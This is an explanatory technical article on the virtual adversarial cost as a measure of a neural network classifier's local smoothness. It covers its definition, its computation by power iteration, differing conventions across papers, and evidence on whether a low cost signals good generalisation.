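# Virtual adversarial cost as a measure of a neural network's local smoothness, and what it says about generalisation

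## A classifier's output and small changes to its input

The virtual adversarial cost measures how much the predictions of a classifier, usually a neural network, can change when its input changes slightly. To compute it at one input, such as a photograph, one searches for the small change that alters the predicted probabilities most, then measures how much they change. A low cost means that the predictions stay nearly constant around that input, a property called local smoothness. Published figures are usually averages over many inputs. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced the cost as a training penalty, on the reasoning that good models tend to have smooth outputs. *Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Shinoda, Worrall and Brostow, 2017) also used it as a score to compare networks trained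 in different ways, including some trained without it.

### Probabilities and how far they move

A classifier assigns a probability to each label that an input might have. For example, the last layer of a classifier that sorts pictures into cats, dogs and frogs might give a picture scores of 1.95 for cat, 0.69 for dog and 0 for frog. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, which gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These three probabilities are the output distribution. If a single answer is needed, it is the label with the highest probability, in this case cat.

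Now suppose that a slight change to the picture moves the output distribution to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The answer is still cat, but the probabilities are clearly different. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts a number on the difference. For each label, multiply the old probability by the natural logarithm of the old probability over the new one, then add up the results:

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 = 0.0851$$

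The divergence is never negative, equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, and has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the distributions. Putting the new distribution first in the same example gives about 0.092. The virtual adversarial cost puts the output for the unchanged input first.

The size of the divergence does not determine whether the classifier's answer changes. If the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, a shift to 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30 changes the answer from cat to dog. The KL divergence of that shift is about 0.001, roughly seventy times smaller than in the first example, where the answer did not change.

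### Perturbations and their size

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel in a colour image). A perturbation is another list of the same length, added to the first. Its size depends on the norm, the rule used to reduce the list to a single number. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares (ordinary straight-line length), and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0), these norms are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

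With three numbers the norms roughly agree. With hundreds they don't, as two changes to an image of 784 pixels show, if brightness runs from 0 to 1:

| Change to the image | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel shifts by 0.1 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first change is ten times smaller than the second in the L∞ norm but nearly three times larger in the L2 norm. So the radius ε, the largest perturbation size that a search may use, means little until one knows the norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the L∞ norm by the precision of the data. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier has no good reason to respond differently to two images that differ by less than that at every pixel. Miyato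 and colleagues define the virtual adversarial cost with the L2 norm.

Small perturbations became a research subject when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that adding a barely perceptible perturbation to an image could make a network misclassify it. They obtained the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error. The altered image is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes in its definition of the term that the original and altered images can look identical to a human.

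Goodfellow and colleagues explain how an imperceptible change can have such an effect using a simple model in which a score is a weighted sum of the pixels. If there are 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and every pixel shifts by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the score, each shift adds only 0.01, but together they add 7.84. After the softmax, a rise of 7.84 in one label's score multiplies that label's odds by about 2,500. If the directions are random instead, most of the shifts cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.28, even though the perturbation has the same size in all three norms. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them. Whether or not that is the whole explanation, this example shows why a test with random noise can miss a sensitivity that a search for the worst direction would find.

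### Test error, generalisation gap and adversarial error

Most of the disagreement about what a low virtual adversarial cost means concerns three measures of a classifier's mistakes, which are easy to confuse.

Test error is the share of unseen, unperturbed inputs that the classifier mislabels. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the error on the training data. A network that makes no mistakes on its training images and mislabels 1% of new ones has a gap of one percentage point. A network that mislabels 5% of both has no gap, though it makes five times as many mistakes on new images. The two measures are equal when a network fits its training data perfectly, which may be why authors often don't separate them. *Deep Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks and Virtual Adversarial Training* (Shinoda, 2017), a master's thesis that preceded the paper with Worrall and Brostow,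 defines generalisation as good performance on previously unseen data, which test error measures. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), the longer account of the method, presents it as a way to manage the gap but reports test errors in its comparisons.

Adversarial error is the share of inputs that a classifier labels wrongly after someone perturbs them to cause mistakes. It can be very different from test error. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error on ordinary images and 99% error on images perturbed within a radius of 0.25 in the L∞ norm. An adversarial error is meaningful only alongside its norm, radius and search method, since a weak search will miss some possible mistakes. *DeepFool* (2015) defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest one that changes the classifier's answer, and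 takes its size as the robustness at that input, so no radius has to be chosen.

### Adversarial and virtual adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation, in the sense of Goodfellow and colleagues, is the perturbation within a given radius that makes the input's true label least probable. Finding a virtual adversarial perturbation does not require the true label, because it is the perturbation within the radius that moves the output distribution furthest from the original, as measured by KL divergence.

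If the earlier picture, with probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog, actually shows a dog, the classifier is wrong. In a simplified case with only two available perturbations, one changes the probabilities to 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, and the other changes them to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. The first is the adversarial perturbation because it halves the probability of dog. The second is the virtual adversarial perturbation because it produces the larger KL divergence from the original output, about 0.21 against 0.05. It also happens to correct the classifier's mistake.

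When the classifier labels a picture correctly and with high confidence, the two searches have nearly the same aim, because moving away from the current output also means moving away from the correct label. Miyato and colleagues defend the substitution in roughly this way in their 2017 paper, arguing that with enough labelled training examples, the model's output should be close to the true distribution. "Virtual" refers to the current output standing in for a missing label.

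Because the search needs no labels, we can compute the virtual adversarial cost for any image. For the same reason, the cost does not directly measure whether the classifier's answers are right. For example, a classifier that gave each of the three labels a probability of one third for every image would have a cost of zero.

### Training methods

The experiments on the virtual adversarial cost compare networks that differ mainly in their training method. The baseline is plain maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network's weights to make the correct labels of the training examples as probable as possible. The other methods are forms of regularisation, meaning additions to the training procedure that should lower the error on new data, though they often raise the error on the training data slightly.

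Two of these additions are older, general methods. L2 regularisation, or weight decay, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Dropout uses only a random subset of the network's units at each update. Shinoda gives the typical probability of keeping a unit as 0.8 for inputs and 0.5 for units inside the network.

Three further methods work by perturbing the inputs:

- Adversarial training adds adversarially perturbed inputs, with their true labels, to the training loss. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the perturbed and the clean inputs equal weight.
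- Virtual adversarial training (VAT) adds the virtual adversarial cost, averaged over the training inputs, to the ordinary loss.
- Random perturbation training uses the same penalty as VAT, but with a perturbation in a random direction in place of the worst one. Miyato and colleagues included it in 2015 to find out how much the choice of direction matters.

Unlike the other methods, the ladder network changes the network itself. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues, 2015), each training input passes through the classifier twice, once without noise and once with random noise added at every layer. A second network, the decoder, estimates each layer's noise-free values from the noisy ones, and its squared errors are added to the classification loss. This procedure doesn't compute a virtual adversarial cost. The ladder network is therefore more informative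 than VAT for anyone who wants to use the cost as a score, because VAT directly trains the network to have a low cost.

### Learning from few labels, and the two image sets

VAT, random perturbation training and ladder networks can all use unlabelled inputs, which plain maximum likelihood and adversarial training cannot. They therefore suit semi-supervised learning, where a small labelled set comes with a much larger unlabelled one. Shinoda's example is medical imaging, where hospitals can readily collect scans but need an expert to mark the tumours. Unlabelled data can only help if the position of the inputs carries some information about their labels. The usual assumption is that two inputs close together in a region with plentiful data should have similar labels. How well this assumption holds for a given set of images does not depend on a trained network's virtual adversarial cost.

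Much of the evidence comes from two standard image sets. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which gives the 784 numbers in the examples above. In many MNIST experiments, described as "permutation invariant", the network receives the pixels as a list without information about which ones are neighbours. Error rates on MNIST are low, and a difference of 0.1 percentage points amounts to ten of the 10,000 test images.

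CIFAR-10 is harder to classify than MNIST. Krizhevsky's page, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Miyato and colleagues also whitened these images before training, which rescales the pixel values and removes the correlations between them. A radius of 2 therefore does not represent the same amount of visible change on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, and virtual adversarial costs from the two datasets are not comparable.

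Comparing virtual adversarial costs is at least well defined within one data set. Suppose two networks are trained on the same 60,000 digits, and the first has the lower cost at the same radius and in the same norm. One view is that this is a sign the first network will also label new digits more accurately. Another is that it shows only that the first network's probabilities change less near its inputs, and that its accuracy must be measured separately.

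## How the virtual adversarial cost is computed

Computing the virtual adversarial cost requires finding the worst perturbation of an input, but an input with hundreds or thousands of pixels has too many possible directions to try them all. Miyato and colleagues instead estimate the worst direction from the curvature of the KL divergence around the input, which takes only a few passes through the network per image. The result is an approximation, and it depends on several choices that papers don't always report.

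### Definition

Write p(y|x) for the probability that the classifier assigns to label y at input x, and r for a perturbation. The divergence that r causes is

$$D(r) = \mathrm{KL}\left[p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|x+r)\right] = \sum_y p(y|x)\ln\frac{p(y|x)}{p(y|x+r)}$$

and the virtual adversarial cost at x is the largest value that D reaches within the radius:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} D(r)$$

The search varies only r and keeps the network's weights fixed. The network's average cost also depends on which inputs are included in the average.

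The virtual adversarial cost is defined using only the network's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same cost, however different their weights are. This is not true of weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, one can double every weight and bias in one layer and halve the weights of the next without changing any output, but the sum of the squared weights will usually change. Miyato and colleagues regard this difference as the most essential one between VAT and penalties on the weights. Because the cost depends only on outputs, it is also defined in the same way for networks with different architectures, as any score used to compare them must be.

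### Names and signs

The same quantity has several names, and one version has the opposite sign. *Distributional Smoothing by Virtual Adversarial Examples* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015), the first version of the paper that introduced the method, called the maximum "distributional smoothness", even though a larger value means a less smooth output. The published version, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2016), put a minus sign in front of the maximum, so that a larger value means a smoother output, and called the result local distributional smoothness (LDS). LDS is zero for a constant output and falls as the output becomes more sensitive. *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others* (Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko, 2016) uses the same definition and therefore writes the VAT penalty as minus LDS.

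In 2017 Miyato and colleagues kept the name LDS but dropped the minus sign, so a higher LDS now meant a less smooth output. Yet they describe a network trained with VAT on MNIST as smoother than the baseline because its average LDS was higher, which is correct only under the 2016 definition. VAT minimises the cost, so this passage most likely still uses the old sign. Shinoda and colleagues use the positive sign, call the quantity both a "loss" and a "cost", and describe it as a measure of the lack of local smoothness.

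| Source | Name | Sign | Smoother output means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues, first version, 2015 | distributional smoothness | positive | a lower value |
| Published version, 2016 | local distributional smoothness (LDS) | negative | a higher value, nearer zero |
| Miyato and colleagues, 2017 | LDS, virtual adversarial loss | positive | a lower value |
| Shinoda and colleagues, 2017 | virtual adversarial loss or cost | positive | a lower value |

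### From a search to a question about curvature

A single gradient is enough to approximate an ordinary adversarial perturbation, because the classification loss normally has a nonzero gradient at the unperturbed input. This gradient, taken with respect to the pixels, points in the direction of steepest increase, and the perturbation is a step of length ε in that direction.

D is never negative, and it equals zero at r = 0, where the two distributions are identical, so r = 0 is a minimum. Because D is smooth, all its first derivatives are zero at that point. The gradient at the input therefore gives no information about which direction increases D the most.

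The next term in the Taylor expansion has to decide. If H is the Hessian of D at r = 0, meaning the matrix of its second derivatives, then for small perturbations

$$D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

For an MNIST image, H has 784 rows and 784 columns. Its eigenvectors are the directions it stretches without turning, and each one's eigenvalue is the factor by which H stretches it. H is symmetric, so we can choose eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of length 1 at right angles to one another, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …. None of the eigenvalues is negative, because D curves upwards or stays flat in every direction from its minimum.

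Any perturbation is a sum of steps a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … along these directions. Substituting this into the approximation gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_1 a_1^2 + \lambda_2 a_2^2 + \dots\right)$$

while the limit on the size of r requires a₁² + a₂² + … ≤ ε². The sum is largest when the whole allowance goes to the direction with the largest eigenvalue. The worst perturbation is then approximately εu₁ or −εu₁, and

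$$\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \varepsilon} D(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2 \lambda_1$$

So for small radii, doubling ε roughly quadruples the cost. VAT multiplies the cost by a coefficient α before adding it to the loss, so when ε is small the penalty's strength is proportional to αε². Miyato and colleagues therefore saw little point in tuning both. In the 2017 paper, they fixed α at 1 in all their benchmark experiments and tuned only ε. At larger radii the approximation is no longer accurate, and the cost can't be calculated from λ₁.

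### What H contains

Abbas and colleagues showed that the quadratic approximation involves a well-known object, a Fisher information matrix:

$$H = \sum_y p(y|x)\,\nabla_x \ln p(y|x)\,\left(\nabla_x \ln p(y|x)\right)^{\top}$$

This matrix uses derivatives with respect to the input, rather than the model's parameters as is usual in statistics, so it describes how the output distribution responds to changes in the pixels.

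The identity follows from differentiating D twice with respect to r. Only the term −Σ p(y|x) ln p(y|x+r) depends on r, and its second derivatives at r = 0 are −Σ p ∇²ln p. The matrix ∇²ln p equals ∇²p/p minus the product of ∇ln p with its own transpose. Multiplying by −p and summing over the labels gives the Fisher matrix minus Σ∇²p. This last sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1 at every input, and the second derivatives of a constant are zero. H therefore equals the Fisher matrix, which can be written using only first derivatives.

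The formula also implies that H has at most C − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, where C is the number of classes. H is a sum of C terms, each of which responds to only one direction in input space, the gradient of one class's probability. The probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and each one is determined by the others. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) proves this bound for what it calls the data information matrix. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) has an equivalent bound and notes that there are typically far fewer classes than input dimensions. At most 9 of the 784 eigenvalues can be non-zero for MNIST, and at most 9 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10. A small enough perturbation in any direction with a zero eigenvalue leaves the output distribution almost unchanged.

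It helps to separate the softmax from the rest of the network. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the scores that enter the softmax, with one row per label, and let p be the list of output probabilities. Then

$$H = J^{\top}\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\right) J$$

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The cost can be low because the scores change slowly with the input (a small J), or because the factor in the middle is small, which happens under saturation. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition*, treat H as proportional to JᵀJ, with J taken from the network's internal representation of a radio signal. On that assumption λ₁ is proportional to the square of a local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change near the signal. For softmax probabilities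 the assumption is rough, because the middle factor differs from one input to the next.

### Why random directions measure something else

In random perturbation training, r is equally likely to point in any direction. If it has length ε, the average of the quadratic approximation in n dimensions is

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n}\left(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n\right)$$

Random perturbations measure the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, while the virtual adversarial cost measures the largest one. Abbas and colleagues derived this contrast for a network whose output is the mean of a normal distribution, where the matrix is proportional to JᵀJ. Miyato and colleagues adopted the contrast in 2017 to explain how VAT differs from random perturbation training.

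The virtual adversarial cost and the average divergence under random perturbations can rank networks' smoothness differently. Suppose that at some image one network has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to 9, and another has nine, each equal to 1. Random perturbations of the same length produce the same average divergence in both networks, but the virtual adversarial cost of the first is nine times as high.

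A random perturbation also causes a much smaller divergence than an adversarial one of the same size. On MNIST the sum of the eigenvalues is at most 9λ₁, so at small radii a random perturbation causes on average at most 9/784, or about 1/87, of the largest divergence. In a related calculation for signals with 256 numbers, Zhao and colleagues count a random perturbation as usefully aligned with a given sensitive direction if the cosine of the angle between them is at least 0.2 in absolute value, and show that at most about 1.2% of random perturbations qualify. With 784 numbers, the same bound falls to about three in ten million. This difference is consistent with the ranges Miyato and colleagues searched for the best radius in supervised training on MNIST, which went up to 50 for random perturbation training but only up to 5 for VAT.

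### The algorithm

Computing H in full and then its eigenvectors would be slow. The number of operations for the eigenvectors grows with the cube of the input size, so a CIFAR-10 image would take about 60 times as many as an MNIST image. Power iteration avoids this by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H. Each multiplication enlarges the part of the vector along u₁ more than any other part, so the vector turns towards u₁. The method needs only the product of H with a vector, so H doesn't have to be computed in full.

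For each input x, the full procedure is:

1. Run the network on x and store the output distribution p(y|x).
2. Draw a random vector d with one normally distributed number per pixel, and rescale it to length 1.
3. Run the network on x + ξd, where ξ is a tiny number such as 0.000001. Use backpropagation to compute g, the gradient of D with respect to the perturbation at that point.
4. Replace d with g divided by its own length.
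5. Carry out steps 3 and 4 a total of K times.
6. Set r = εd.
7. Run the network on x + r and compute the KL divergence of the new output from the stored one.

The average of the results over all inputs is the network's score.

Step 3 multiplies d by H. Second derivatives describe how the gradient changes, so Hd is approximately the gradient at ξd minus the gradient at zero, divided by ξ. The gradient at zero vanishes, as explained above, so only the gradient at ξd is needed. The division by ξ is also unnecessary because step 4 rescales the result. ξ sets how far from the input the method probes the curvature, while ε is the size of the perturbation whose effect it finally measures. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 0.000001 in all their 2017 experiments, a step small enough that rounding errors can matter.

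Step 7 uses the actual divergence, not the estimate ½ε²λ₁, so the quadratic approximation affects only the choice of direction. Since r lies within the radius, the computed value can't exceed the true maximum, apart from rounding error, but it can fall short if the direction is poor.

Scoring one input takes K + 2 forward passes (one on the clean input, K for the search and one on the final perturbed input) and K backward passes. With K = 1, scoring the 10,000 MNIST test images takes 30,000 forward and 10,000 backward passes. Training with VAT takes more computation because it also needs gradients for the weights. Miyato and colleagues count K + 2 backpropagations per update: K for the search, one for the penalty and one for the ordinary loss. With K = 1, they estimate that training takes at most three times as much computation as it would without the penalty.

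During training, VAT also holds the clean output p(y|x) fixed and adjusts only the output for the perturbed input, although an update could reduce the divergence by moving either distribution. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues found that this performed better than letting both move. The choice doesn't affect a score, because computing one doesn't change the weights.

### Where published descriptions differ

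Algorithm 1 in the 2017 paper leaves out the factor ε. It sets the perturbation to g divided by its length, which always gives a perturbation of length 1. An earlier equation in the same paper multiplies this by ε, and so does the algorithm in the first version of 2015, so the omission is presumably a misprint. Code that followed the printed steps would use a radius of 1 whatever value of ε the user chose. Where the quadratic approximation holds, it would give about a quarter of the correct cost for ε = 2, and a hundred times the correct cost for ε = 0.1.

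The norm can also be unclear. Shinoda and colleagues define the perturbation with the L2 norm but write that they generated the perturbations in their experiments with the L∞ norm. Shinoda's thesis, which describes the same models, gives the L2 norm for all of them. L2 is also the more plausible reading because the paper's scores use ε = 5.0. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an L2 perturbation of that size spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 0.18, which is large but possible, whereas an L∞ limit of 5 would allow every pixel to change by five times the whole brightness range. The eigenvector argument also depends on the L2 norm, since under an L∞ limit the worst perturbation is in general not a multiple of u₁.

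A third difference is in the search. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the "Virtual Adversarial Method" in a software library for attacking and defending classifiers. As printed, the algorithm starts with a random vector d of length 1 and measures the slope of D at x + d, a full unit from the input, while Miyato and colleagues measure it at x + ξd. It estimates the slope by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 785 evaluations per iteration for an MNIST image instead of one backpropagation. It then adds the slope to d, whereas power iteration would replace d with the slope.

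Adding to d at each iteration, instead of replacing it, can slow the search for u₁. If the quadratic approximation held at that distance, each iteration would multiply d by H plus the identity matrix, so the components of d in the many directions that don't change the output would keep their full length. Take an image of 784 pixels at which H has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 4.9, and a typical random start whose component along u₁ is 1/28. After one iteration in the toolbox's form, d would still be mostly random, and its divergence would be about 4% of the maximum. One ordinary power iteration would find u₁ exactly. Two scores may therefore not be comparable even if they have the same ε, the same K and the same name for the method.

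### A worked example

A classifier with two input numbers and two labels is simple enough to show every step. Suppose its logit, the first label's score minus the second's, is 3x₁ + 4x₂ plus a constant, and equals 1 at the input of interest. The softmax then gives the first label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731 and the second 0.269. The boundary between the two labels lies where the logit is 0.

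The weights (3, 4) have length 5. For two labels, the Fisher matrix reduces to the product of the two probabilities times the weight vector multiplied by its own transpose:

$$H = 0.1966 \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 12 \\ 12 & 16 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.77 & 2.36 \\ 2.36 & 3.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.1966 × 25 = 4.915 and 0. The first belongs to the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is the weight vector rescaled to length 1. The second belongs to (0.8, −0.6), along which the logit doesn't change. For ε = 0.1, the quadratic estimate of the cost is ½ × 0.01 × 4.915 = 0.0246.

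Suppose the random start is d = (1, 0). Multiplying by H gives (1.77, 2.36), and rescaling this to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). One iteration has found the eigenvector exactly, and a second would change nothing. The perturbation is r = (0.06, 0.08), which raises the logit to 1.5. From d = (−1, 0), the same steps lead to (−0.06, −0.08), which lowers the logit to 0.5. The two results are equally long and lie on the same line, but their divergences differ:

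| Perturbation | Logit | Probability of first label | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.06, −0.08), towards the boundary | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.0263 |
| (0.06, 0.08), away from the boundary | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.0226 |
| (0.08, −0.06), at right angles to both | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0 |

The virtual adversarial cost is the largest of these, 0.0263. The quadratic estimate, 0.0246, lies between the first two values. It is the same for r and −r because rᵀHr doesn't depend on the sign of r. Power iteration is equally likely to return r or −r, depending only on whether the random start points slightly towards the boundary or slightly away from it. A single run therefore gives either 0.0263 or 0.0226. The average, 0.0245, is about 7% below the true cost.

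Both signs of the eigenvector are equally valid answers, so *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) computes the divergence for each and keeps the larger, which adds only one forward pass per input. The sign may matter less in training, because each update draws a new starting vector and both signs get used over time. When the cost serves as a measurement, a poor choice of sign stays in the score unless the search is repeated, so it makes sense to try both.

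### How many iterations are enough

In the example, one iteration was enough because there were only two classes. H then has at most one non-zero eigenvalue, so a single multiplication by H turns any starting vector that isn't perpendicular to u₁ into a multiple of u₁, if ξ is small enough for the approximation to hold.

With ten classes, the first multiplication by H still makes most of the progress. On MNIST, the output doesn't respond to at least 775 directions, and most of a random starting vector's length lies in them. The first multiplication removes these components and leaves a mixture of at most nine directions. Further iterations only have to find the dominant direction among those.

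How much the sorting matters depends on the eigenvalues and on luck with the start. Suppose that only two eigenvalues are non-zero and the second is half the first. The table gives the divergence that the method would find, as a share of the maximum, under the quadratic approximation:

| Iterations (K) | Start with equal parts along u₁ and u₂ | Start with three times as much along u₂ |
|---|---|---|
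| 1 | 90% | 65% |
| 2 | 97% | 82% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% |

If the second eigenvalue were a tenth of the first, one iteration from the equal start would reach 99%. If the two were nearly equal, the method would take many iterations to converge to u₁, but this would hardly affect the cost, because any mixture of the two directions would be about as bad as the worst direction.

In most experiments, K = 1 is enough for training. In their first version, Miyato and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with 1, 2 and 4 iterations and averaged the results over 50 versions of each data set. For one combination of data and network, the test errors were 8.0, 8.2 and 8.1%, and the errors varied just as little for the other three combinations. However, these data sets had only two classes, and in theory the first iteration already gives the exact direction in that case. The result was therefore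 almost inevitable, and it is weak evidence about problems with more classes.

The 2017 experiments are a better test. Miyato and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images and got test errors of 14.18% for K = 1, 14.19% for K = 2 and 14.25% for K = 4. The standard deviations between runs were 0.16 to 0.38 percentage points, so the differences are well within chance. They also compared the average virtual adversarial cost of networks trained with different values of K, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The cost changed considerably between K = 0, which is random perturbation training, and K = 1, then levelled off. They describe the change as an increase, which means a smoother network if they use the older sign convention here too.

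Miyato and colleagues conclude that λ₁ must have been far larger than λ₂ in their experiments. That may be true, but a smaller gap could also explain the results. Even when λ₁ is only twice λ₂, one iteration from an average start gets most of the way to the maximum, and the next update begins from a new random vector. Miyato and colleagues also warn that such a large gap isn't guaranteed, and that K = 1 might not be sufficient with another data set or model.

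Shinoda tested the choice again on MNIST with K from 1 to 5. The models were VAT and two combinations of VAT with the ladder network, one that adds the virtual adversarial cost to the ladder network's loss and one that adds virtual adversarial perturbations to its noise. Shinoda ran each setting five times for 25 passes through the data, which wasn't long enough for the networks to finish learning. The number of iterations had no significant effect on test error. There were hints of a small improvement for VAT at K = 3 and a steady improvement for the ladder network with added perturbations, but the runs varied too much to confirm either. Shinoda cites this experiment in one chapter of the thesis as confirmation that more iterations don't help, but says more fairly in the closing evaluation that the experiments weren't thorough enough to interpret.

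Later authors have mostly accepted K = 1, and Zhao and colleagues still used it in 2026. *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) applies power iteration to image transformations instead of pixel changes, and uses one iteration because Miyato and colleagues had reported that one was enough. However, its H describes the parameters of the transformations, which is quite different from the setting in which Miyato and colleagues tested K, so their result may not carry over.

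None of these experiments scored a single trained network with different values of K, although anyone using the cost as a measurement would want to know how K affects the score. A direction that is good enough for training may still give too low a score, and the shortfall could differ between the networks being compared. Miyato and colleagues seem to have allowed for this in 2015, when they trained their MNIST networks with one iteration but used ten to plot how smooth the networks had become. With K = 10, a score takes 12 forward and 10 backward passes per input, or 13 forward passes with both signs. This is little compute compared with training, so one can raise K until the average score stops rising.

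## The case that a low cost signals good generalisation

The main reason to expect accurate classifiers to have a low virtual adversarial cost is the smoothness assumption, which holds that small changes to an input rarely change its correct label. For example, a handwritten 3 is still a 3 after every pixel shifts slightly. Miyato and colleagues treat this assumption as a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing any training data. They argue that the outputs of most natural systems vary smoothly with their inputs, because the underlying physical laws are often differential equations.

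### From one training example to its neighbourhood

If a network gives different labels to an image and a slightly altered copy, and the correct label is the same for both, the network must be wrong about at least one of them. We can tell this without knowing the correct label. Large networks can fit the same training examples in many ways, some of which make the output swing sharply between one example and the next. The training labels don't support those swings, so a network that has them is probably fitting noise.

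A low cost implies the opposite. Suppose the network gives the correct label of a training image a probability of 0.99, and the cost at that image is 0.1. The KL divergence is then at most 0.1 everywhere within the radius, so the correct label keeps a probability of at least 0.87 there. If the correct label is the same throughout that neighbourhood, the network classifies all of it correctly.

This argument alone covers few new images, because a new image rarely lies within a small radius of a training image. The rest of the case depends on the cluster assumption, which holds that inputs form dense groups and that inputs in the same group usually share a label. The boundary between two labels should then run through the sparse regions between groups. If the cost is low at many inputs throughout a group, the boundary can't easily cut through the group, and a few labelled examples can determine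 the label of the whole group. Computing the cost doesn't require labels, so it can also be measured at unlabelled inputs that lie between the labelled ones.

Miyato and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the cost was highest near the boundary between the labels. The penalty therefore acted most strongly there and pushed the boundary out of the clusters, while the labels of the 8 points spread to the points around them. They compare the process to label propagation, an older method that labels unlabelled points by assuming that nearby points tend to have the same label.

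### Sixteen training points

The published version of the paper that introduced VAT includes an experiment designed to make overfitting easy. Miyato and colleagues placed two classes of points along a pair of arcs or a pair of circles in a plane, then embedded the plane in a 100-dimensional space. They trained the networks on only 16 points, few enough that very different networks could fit them perfectly. They repeated the experiment 50 times with new samples and averaged the results.

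Before training, the average cost was close to zero because the network gave nearly equal probabilities to both labels everywhere. During training, the cost rose quickly under plain maximum likelihood and slowly under VAT. Both networks ended with no training errors, but the VAT network had a much lower test error and therefore a smaller generalisation gap. Miyato and colleagues take this as a sign that keeping the cost low during training reduces overfitting.

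At the start of these curves, the untrained network has almost the lowest possible cost but does no better than guessing, so a low cost alone is not enough to signal good generalisation. A more defensible claim is that, among networks that fit the same training data about equally well, the one with the lower cost will usually make fewer mistakes on new data.

Miyato and colleagues also plotted the decision boundaries from six training methods. Plain maximum likelihood and L2 regularisation gave clearly wrong boundaries on both data sets. Dropout gave a plausible one for the circles but not for the arcs, and random perturbation training did the reverse. Only adversarial training and VAT gave sensible boundaries for both. The paper adds that L2 regularisation, dropout and random perturbations can also make a network very smooth, but that this reduces its accuracy. So even in the original paper,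 a low cost alone is not enough for good generalisation, and the advantage of VAT is that it keeps the cost low while still fitting the labels.

The published version of the paper plots the test errors from this experiment but doesn't list the numbers. The first version has a table, but it comes from a different setup, with 20 training points in 500 dimensions and networks that used either rectified linear units or sigmoid units, which map their input to a value between 0 and 1. The entries are test errors in per cent, averaged over 50 versions of each data set. The VAT column is for one power iteration.

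| Data and units | No penalty | L2 | Dropout | Random perturbation | Adversarial | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcs, rectified linear | 17.4 | 12.6 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| Arcs, sigmoid | 7.3 | 7.5 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Circles, rectified linear | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Circles, sigmoid | 15.2 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 11.4 |

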